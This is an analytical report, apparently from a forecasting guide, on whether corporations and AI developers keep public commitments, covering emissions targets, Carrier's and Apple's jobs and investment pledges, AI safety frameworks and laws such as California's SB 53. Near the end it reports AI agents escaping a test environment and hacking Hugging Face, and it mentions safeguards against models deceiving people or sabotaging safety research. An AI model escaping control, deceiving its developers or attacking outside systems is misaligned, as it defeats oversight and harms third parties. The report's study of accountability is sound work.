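Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly when the results came out. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them saw no significant worsening in media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was a lower environmental score from the rating firm MSCI for companies that missed easy targets.

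When companies announced their 2020 targets, by contrast, their media sentiment and environmental scores improved significantly, although their share prices did not. An earlier draft, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), looked at new targets more generally and reported gains of 1.3% for media sentiment and 2.1% and 3.9% for two environmental ratings. These gains are small, but companies that missed their targets did not measurably lose them.

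The study cannot rule out a small penalty, because 88 failures are too few to detect one reliably. It did not measure how customers, employees or regulators reacted. Its news search looked for keywords in headlines, so it would have missed failures mentioned only in the body of an article. The companies reported their own outcomes, and they were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. Most importantly, every company in the sample had disclosed a target, so the study cannot show whether disclosing one makes a company more likely to meet it.

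Media attention may help. Companies whose emissions received more coverage met their targets more often and quietly dropped fewer of them, though these companies may differ in other ways. Shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8% and in FedEx by 4.2%, adjusted for market movements, around the time of headlines about their missed targets. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a company can be better off quietly dropping a target than admitting that it failed.

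Outsiders can't easily expose the companies whose targets disappeared, because the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming those companies, Lu told Columbia News Service. There will soon be many more outcomes to check, since 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026).

### Carrier's furnace factory

In February 2016 Carrier, which makes heating and cooling equipment, announced it would move production from Indianapolis to Monterrey, Mexico, and cut 1,400 jobs. State and city officials clawed back $1.6 million of earlier incentives. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, promised to stop the move and threatened the company with tariffs. Three weeks after he won the election, Carrier agreed to keep making furnaces in Indianapolis.

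Carrier tweeted that it would keep "close to 1,000" jobs, while Trump said more than 1,100, according to Snopes. The state offered up to $7 million in return for at least 1,069 jobs, Fortune (2016) reported. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, that figure included 269 research and headquarters jobs that Carrier had always planned to keep, so the deal saved at most 800. Of the $7 million, $5 million was a tax credit for keeping jobs, and Carrier had to retain all 1,069 for 12 years to earn it in full.

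Carrier had said it would still move about 600 other jobs to Mexico. It laid off nearly 340 workers in July 2017 and another 215 the following January, but these cuts matched that plan and did not break the agreement. Bach (2018), in *Carrier Factory ‘Saved’ By Donald Trump to Lay Off 200 More Workers*, nevertheless wrote that the deal seemed to have been largely abandoned.

In 2020 PolitiFact's *Fewer jobs, but plant remains open* reported that about 700 jobs remained at the plant, by the union's count, and that Carrier had invested $26 million after promising $16 million. PolitiFact fairly rated Trump's promise to save the plant as kept. Whether Carrier was meeting its own job target is less clear. The 700 factory jobs and 269 office jobs add up to 969, but the union's figure was approximate and may have left out supervisors. Carrier must send the state an exact count each year, but its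 training-grant contract, the Indiana Economic Development Corporation's *Skills Enhancement Fund (SEF) Grant Agreement*, makes those reports confidential. Only repayments are public. The final result is not due until the 12 years end.

The two parts of Carrier's promise also conflicted. The $16 million was for automation, which the company's chief executive had said would eventually mean fewer jobs at the factory, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Indiana approves US$7M tax break to keep Carrier plant*. A drafter who wants to protect jobs should check that the promised investment won't eliminate them.

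The Carrier deal changed the company's plans more than most deals do. Indiana's commerce secretary said Carrier had been putting the final touches on a $52 million plant in Monterrey. But bad publicity alone probably didn't change the company's mind. Months of criticism had led only to an agreement with the union to save an unclear number of jobs. Carrier made its larger promise when Donald Trump, its best-known critic, was about to gain power over tariffs.

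### Apple's national totals

Apple's promises are much larger and much harder to check. Since 2018 it has announced four totals for its spending in the United States.

| Announced | Total | New jobs | Average per year | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $350 billion over five years | 20,000 | $70 billion | January 2023 |
| April 2021 | $430 billion over five years | 20,000 | $86 billion | April 2026 |
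| February 2025 | $500 billion over four years | 20,000 | $125 billion | February 2029 |
| August 2025 | Raised to $600 billion over four years | No new figure | $150 billion | 2029 |

Most of the first total was money that Apple was already spending or would owe anyway. Apple (2018) included $275 billion for five years of purchases from American suppliers at the current pace of $55 billion a year. It also included about $38 billion in tax on foreign profits that a new law required it to pay. That leaves about $37 billion, or 11% of that total, and Apple may already have planned to spend some of it.

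The periods also overlap. Apple replaced its 2018 pledge 21 months early and its 2021 pledge 14 months early, so adding the headline figures together counts nearly three years of spending twice.

Analysts disagreed about whether Apple could meet its February 2025 pledge of $500 billion. David Vogt of the bank UBS called it "completely unrealistic mechanically". He said Apple was spending only about $10 billion a year on capital projects and using most of its spare cash to buy back shares (Botros, *Trump takes a victory lap on Apple’s $500 billion U.S. investment*, 2025). Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson estimated that Apple's existing U.S. commitments already exceeded $150 billion a year, so it could reach the total in three to four years with little or no growth (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Apple plans $500 billion in US investment, 20,000 research jobs*, 2025).

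Both can be right, because $500 billion was implausible as new investment but required almost no new spending if it included everything Apple spent, such as ordinary purchases from suppliers. MacDailyNews' *Apple increases American commitment to $600 billion, announces ambitious program* (2025) reported in August that the pledge had grown to $600 billion. Even that is $150 billion a year, no more than Luria's estimate of what Apple was already spending.

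The total does include some real projects. In July 2026, Apple (2026) announced an agreement worth more than $30 billion with the chipmaker Broadcom, under which Broadcom will spend $1.5 billion on its factories in Fort Collins, Colorado. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Apple to invest $30 billion in US chip manufacturing*, counted the deal as part of the $600 billion. But the agreement runs for six years, so some of the spending will probably come after the pledge has ended.

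Outsiders know about the results mostly from Apple. Apple (2021) said it had "significantly outpaced" its 2018 spending goal and was on track to create the first 20,000 jobs by 2023. In 2025 it said it had hired 20,000 research and development workers in five years, according to Fortune (2025), but the number of jobs added would be smaller if some of those hires replaced people who left. The 2021 pledge fell due in April 2026. In announcing it, Apple gave no starting headcount and said it had no obligation to update its forecasts. A forecaster who can't find a published result should record that pledge as having disappeared without report.

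One part of the 2021 pledge was much easier to check, because North Carolina had put it in a contract. Apple had announced a campus near Raleigh with at least 3,000 jobs. The contract required 378 jobs by the end of 2024, 990 by the end of 2025 and 2,700 by 2031, according to *Apple gets more time to meet required NC hiring, investment goals* (Athans, 2025). Apple paused the project in 2024 and said then that it had added more than 600 people in Raleigh. In November 2025, about five weeks before the deadline for 990 jobs, the state gave Apple four more years. Until June 2025, state law had capped such extensions at two years, AppleInsider reported. The deal could still be worth up to $845 million to Apple, according to MacRumors' *Apple Granted Reset on New Campus Deal* (2025).

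Apple may have been rewarded for its first national pledge long before the pledge fell due. Snow (2025) notes in *Apple's $500 billion promise* that the company won exemptions from Trump's tariffs in 2019, although its chief executive had also lobbied for them in person. It is also hard for a president to punish a failure when the pledge falls due after he has left office. The 2018 pledge fell due under Joe Biden and the 2021 pledge under Trump, and the February 2025 pledge will fall due a few weeks after Trump's term ends.

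### When attention works

Public attention is more likely to help if the promise has a deadline and people know when the result will be published. Jiang and colleagues propose that companies announce their emissions results on fixed dates, as they do with earnings. It also helps if a single company is responsible. The European carmakers' average emissions were published every year, but no company had its own target.

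Someone also has to check on the promise after news coverage ends. PolitiFact did this for Carrier because it tracks presidents' promises, and the AI Safety Index grades AI companies' safety practices. Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues its Quadrennial Politicking Press Release* said in 2025 that it would be useful if somebody tracked all of Apple's promises.

Finally, the audience must be able to withhold something the company wants. Newspaper readers can usually only complain, which may be why reports to the public had less effect on subsidies than reports to legislators.

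A company should care most about its reputation with a government that it will ask for money again. Listed companies that met their job targets won more subsidies later, but that may be because well-run companies do better at both. Large employers seem to have little to fear from breaking a promise. Ohio kept supporting General Motors after the company closed its Lordstown plant, and Indiana offered Carrier $7 million within ten months of the company's announcement that it was moving production to Mexico. A forecaster should therefore give the risk of losing later support more weight for an ordinary company that often applies to the same agency than for one the state is unwilling to lose.

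Before raising an estimate because of publicity, a forecaster can ask who will be watching when the promise falls due and what they can do if the company breaks it.

| Promise | Who will be looking | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A typical 2020 emissions target | Almost nobody | Very little |
| Carrier's 1,069 jobs | The state and the union | The state can demand repayment; the union can publicise cuts |
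| Apple's $600 billion | Perhaps a few journalists and analysts | Report a failure, if they can establish one |
| Apple's North Carolina campus | The state committee that awarded the grant | Withhold payment or extend the deadline again |

If the answer is "nobody" or "nothing", the estimate should stay where it was, however many cameras were at the announcement.

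## How AI companies have kept their safety commitments so far

AI companies have made their best-known safety promises at the White House and at international summits. Academics and campaign groups do most of the checking, mainly using what the companies choose to publish.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The commitments had no deadline, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same subjects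 took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They checked what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 52%.

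| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in a table. Full marks would raise the average to 23%.)

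These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves. Some of the companies with zeros also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Still, some disclosure is possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security. The other companies' zeros should be recorded as "not shown" rather than "missed".

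High scores can mislead too. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got full marks for labelling. All 16 described what their models can do, but a company that sells a model would do that anyway.

The scoring also gives a rare measure of how vague a set of promises is. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and at first agreed on 76% of them. Two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. For instance, the companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got that point for partnering with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

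The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Electric utilities in Climate Challenge showed a similar gap between early and late joiners. Both groups of AI companies had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the first group's extra two months probably explain little of the difference. The first group contained most of the large developers, and the commitments suited their business best. The study has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether signing changed anything.

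### Twenty companies and a deadline in Paris

The next big promise was much easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the following summit, in France, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies had signed by then.

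In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists which of the 20 signatories have published a safety policy.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
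| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies, or 60%, kept the promise. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight that had not kept it, including all three Chinese signatories. Two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

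The 60% of companies that published frameworks (12 of 20) is close to the 63% of job targets that listed companies met, but the similarity is partly coincidental. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they could keep the promise without doing anything new. Of the other 17 companies, nine (53%) published one. The deadline probably prompted some of them, since more than half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). xAI had only a draft at first, and its finished version dates from August 2025, six months late.

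The result is worse under a stricter count, which requires companies to keep every part of the promise. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not done so. It named Meta and xAI, which had each published a document, as well as Mistral, so publishing one was not enough to pass. Ohio's auditors similarly fail a company that misses either of its two targets.

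Holding a company to its framework can be hard even when the framework is complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 documents against 65 criteria and found that vague commitments often make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The paper adds that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their rules.

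### Promises to stop

In the Seoul text, companies also made a second, far more demanding promise not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company could set its own thresholds, though, and could let its approach "evolve" as long as it explained the change in public.

Four of the largest signatories have since weakened their promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of their frameworks.

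| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development or delay release whenever its safety measures fall behind (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose remaining risk it rates "medium" or lower (2023) | Halt development of a model at the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, with an exception for rivals' behaviour (April 2025) |
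| Google DeepMind | Put further development or release on hold (version 1.0) | A plan that "may" include a hold (version 2.0), then no such promise (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level; no release at the "high" level | Develop or release with mitigations (April 2026) |

Some limits remain. Google, for example, still requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model to the public. But the company no longer promises to halt, so failing to halt would not break a promise.

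OpenAI's exception lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if it is already on sale elsewhere. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. The company's leaders can reject recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee can reverse their decision. OpenAI has no written duty to notify any outside body when a model exceeds its limits.

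Anthropic gave the fullest explanation for a change. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) said that the company had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but that its tests could not show whether one had. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory trials had finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government had not. The company added that some of the safeguards later models would need may be impossible for one company to provide alone, and cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

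The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but argued that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Instead, it offered a public roadmap of nonbinding goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

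The index's reviewers were not persuaded. They warned of a race to the bottom if every company may relax its rules when its rivals do, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute also drew the opposite lesson from the unclear thresholds. It wants Anthropic to replace them with numerical ones tied to risk and to restore the promise to pause. It also has little confidence in a coordinated pause. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported having that option, but only if rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. None of them specified what would trigger the pause or who would judge it.

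Other critics questioned whether anyone should trust such promises again. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't.

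The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The index's 37 indicators include whether a company's people endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to treat the grades as opinions, but they matter less for the halt promises, because anyone can compare the companies' old and new wording.

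Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, since pausing hurts a company more if its rivals keep going. But by its own account, Anthropic recognised in 2023 that it would probably struggle to carry out the later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would be coordinating by the time those safeguards were needed. It still promised to pause, without making an exception in case governments did not coordinate. The old promise is most fairly described as "amended", because Anthropic changed it openly and before any situation that, in its view, required a pause. Even so, the company did not carry out the original promise.

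The new version, a promise to pause only if rivals do too, should be easier to keep but worth less. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a company $2 billion if its rivals also paused and $20 billion if they didn't. Under the new promise, the company never risks losing the $20 billion, so it is more likely to keep its word. But if every company makes the same promise, none has to pause first, and they can all keep their word without ever pausing.

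Anthropic did keep a cheaper part of its original policy. It had promised stricter safeguards for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 it introduced them for the relevant models as a precaution, although unsure whether those models had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic described the cost as reasonable and said the policy led its staff to build better filters for dangerous content. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence that a promise can change what a company does even without a penalty for breaking it.

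Anthropic's policy is also becoming harder to keep track of. The company issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* shows five more since February 2026.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

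This promise included a quantity, a baseline and a deadline, but OpenAI did not publish the baseline in figures or explain what work would count, and outsiders can't see how it divides up its chips. The public learned about the result mainly because people left. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

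Strictly speaking, the promise is not due until July 2027. OpenAI's computing power has grown so much that a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023 would now be a small share of the total. OpenAI could plausibly say that alignment research elsewhere in the company has used that much, and nobody outside could check. Someone drafting a similar promise could prevent this by requiring the company to report each year how much computing power alignment research used, with a fixed definition of alignment research and an auditor who can see the records.

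### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one on 16 April. Google said that the first version was "experimental" and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

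Both sides can defend their reading because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text tied reporting to the day of release. The first required reports on significant new models, and the second required openness about how companies assess risks. Google published early if release means general availability, which came in June, but late if it means the day the public could first use the model. The second reading fits the purpose better, because a warning is most useful before people start using the product. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by requiring the report on the first day that anyone outside the company gets access, whatever the company calls the release.

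### Scoring the commitments

The table rates seven of these commitments on the four features of a promise and on their cost to the company. The ratings are judgements. Salience here means attention to the outcome rather than to the announcement.

| Commitment | Specificity | Verification | Penalty | Salience | Cost to the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' abilities (White House) | Low | Outsiders can read the reports | None | Low | Low | All 16 companies reported something |
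| Protect model weights (White House) | Medium | Almost none | None | Low | Medium to high | Unknown; 11 of 16 showed no evidence |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | High | Outsiders can see who published | None | Medium | Low | 12 of 20 published |
| Halt if risks are too high (Seoul and company frameworks) | Low | The company mostly judges itself | None | High among specialists | Possibly enormous | Four large companies weakened their versions |
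| Add safeguards against weapons misuse (Anthropic) | Medium | Mostly the company's own account | None | Medium | Moderate | Kept, according to Anthropic |
| Give 20% of computing power to alignment (OpenAI) | Medium | None | None | High after the resignations | High | Not yet due; reportedly far short in 2024 |
| Publish a prompt safety report (Google) | Low on timing | Outsiders can see the date | None | Medium | Low | Three weeks after public release |

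The cost of keeping a promise fits the outcomes best, as it did for subsidies and industry pledges. The companies mostly kept promises that cost them little or were useful to them anyway, and weakened or apparently neglected those that would have slowed them down or taken chips away from products. The Seoul deadline doesn't fit this pattern well, because eight of the 20 signatories failed to publish a full framework even though writing one costs a large company very little. Everyone could also see who had not published, so being easy to check does not seem to have been enough to make companies keep the promise, as was also true of the European carmakers.

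The AI companies also rewrote their halt promises before they had to act on them, much as Texas cut job targets shortly before they fell due. Unlike Texas, which made its changes in secret, the AI companies published their new wording, which makes it easier to include the original promises when counting how many were kept.

The carmakers' agreement may have delayed a binding law by years, but this pattern has not reappeared as clearly with AI companies. Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape early AI rules, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws mostly require companies to publish and follow a framework they design themselves, so they don't restore the promises to halt.

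The seven commitments provide no evidence on the effect of penalties, because none of them had one. The table also can't prove that cost determines whether a promise is kept. For example, companies might keep three of six promises and break the three most expensive. Even if cost had no effect, that split would occur by chance one time in 20. But a reader looking for a pattern would have been just as impressed if specificity, verification or salience had matched the results. With four unrelated features, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 19%.

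AI companies' record so far is limited evidence that the cost of keeping a promise predicts whether a company keeps it. The outcomes are not always clear-cut, the same few companies appear repeatedly, and whoever rates the cost of a promise already knows how it turned out. Some cases are also well known because something went wrong. A forecaster can reasonably give cost the most weight when judging an AI company's next promise, but mainly because of the much larger record from other industries.

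## AI safety commitments that the law can enforce or outsiders can inspect

Companies faced no penalty for breaking the seven AI commitments scored above. Since January 2026, California can penalize large developers that don't follow their safety frameworks, which companies had been writing voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires each large developer to follow its framework but lets the developer decide what the framework contains.

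### How California turns a framework into a duty

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

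The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. But the law sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company that sets its thresholds very high may never have to act on them.

The law also sets deadlines for large developers.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
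| Publish a report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | On or before the day of deployment |
| Publish a materially changed framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |
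| Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |

The first deadline would have narrowed the dispute over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a model counts as deployed when the company lets outsiders use it, whatever the company calls the release. But the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so Google might still have argued that its "experimental" version didn't count.

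Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law provides no such defence for breaking the framework itself.

A large developer that violates these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties but face no fine under this provision.

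### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher fine for repeated violations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has supported the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, both stricter than California's.

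The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

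| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
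| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale. A company that signs the code gives the Commission its full framework but may have to publish only a summary. The public can therefore check less of what a company promised in Europe than in California, although the regulator can check more.

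### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticised companies over their Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

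OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had stated in the safety report published with the model that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

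The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already had the top score in the world on tests of completing tasks alone. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no separate case over the model, so it remains undecided whether OpenAI broke the law.

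| Reading of the framework | What the attorney general would have to prove |
|---|---|
| High cyber risk is enough to require the safeguards | OpenAI released the model without them |
| The model must also have long-range autonomy | OpenAI released the model without them, and the model had an ability that nobody can measure reliably |

As a made-up example, if a court were equally likely to accept either reading, and the attorney general had a 90% chance of proving a breach under the first and a 20% chance under the second, the overall chance would be 55%. Had the framework clearly stated the first reading, the chance would have been 90%, or 35 percentage points higher, for the same conduct by OpenAI. The vague sentence also gives officials a reason not to bring the case, especially when they could win only a small fine.

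A drafter can prevent this by naming the condition, the test for it, and what the company must do if the test is inconclusive. If OpenAI's commitment had said, "If our tests cannot rule out long-range autonomy, we will assume the model has it," its uncertainty would have been a reason to add the safeguards. Anthropic took that approach with its weapons safeguards in May 2025.

### What a $1 million fine adds to the decision

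The smallest company with the full set of duties has just over $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of its revenue.

The table applies the decision rule to a company at the threshold and to a hypothetical one with $20 billion in revenue. It assumes that following the framework requires the company to delay a release by a month, which costs it 5% of that month's revenue. It also assumes a 50% chance that someone finds a breach, a 30% chance that the state punishes it, and that officials impose the maximum fine.

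| | $500 million a year | $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a one-month delay | $2.1 million | $83 million |
| Expected fine at $1 million | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| Expected fine at 3% of revenue | $2.25 million | $90 million |

Under SB 53, the larger company would break its framework unless it expected to lose almost $83 million in reputation and future support. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the expected fine would rise to only $1 million. A fine of 3% of revenue could be just large enough to change both companies' decisions, but regulators rarely start with the maximum fine.

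The cost of delay is the least certain of these figures. A company with a popular product might lose almost no revenue from a month's delay, while one whose rival had just released a better model might lose customers for years. The law also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted every day or every missing safeguard separately, the total fine could be much larger, but the $20 billion company would need to expect fines for more than 550 violations before the fines alone exceeded the cost of delay.

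### Other ways to make a breach expensive

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the hack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The other categories are catastrophic harm, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

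California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. He opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

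These are allegations. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

The suit could hurt OpenAI much more than an SB 53 fine because it also includes a request for a court order. If a judge barred certain tests until OpenAI had better safeguards, the company would face the delay it had tried to avoid, and so would have gained little by breaking its promise.

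Private groups can also sue under the same unfair-competition law, without relying on the attorney general. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is still only a risk.

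Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI because of concessions it made to him when it restructured in 2025. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A court would need more precise terms to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

SB 53 may do more to expose breaches than to punish them. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a violation or a specific danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and share the reports with directors every quarter. Outsiders heard about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power mainly from people who had left, so protecting those who stay could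 bring more breaches to light.

An investigation can still stall if the company doesn't cooperate. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### Evaluators inside the companies

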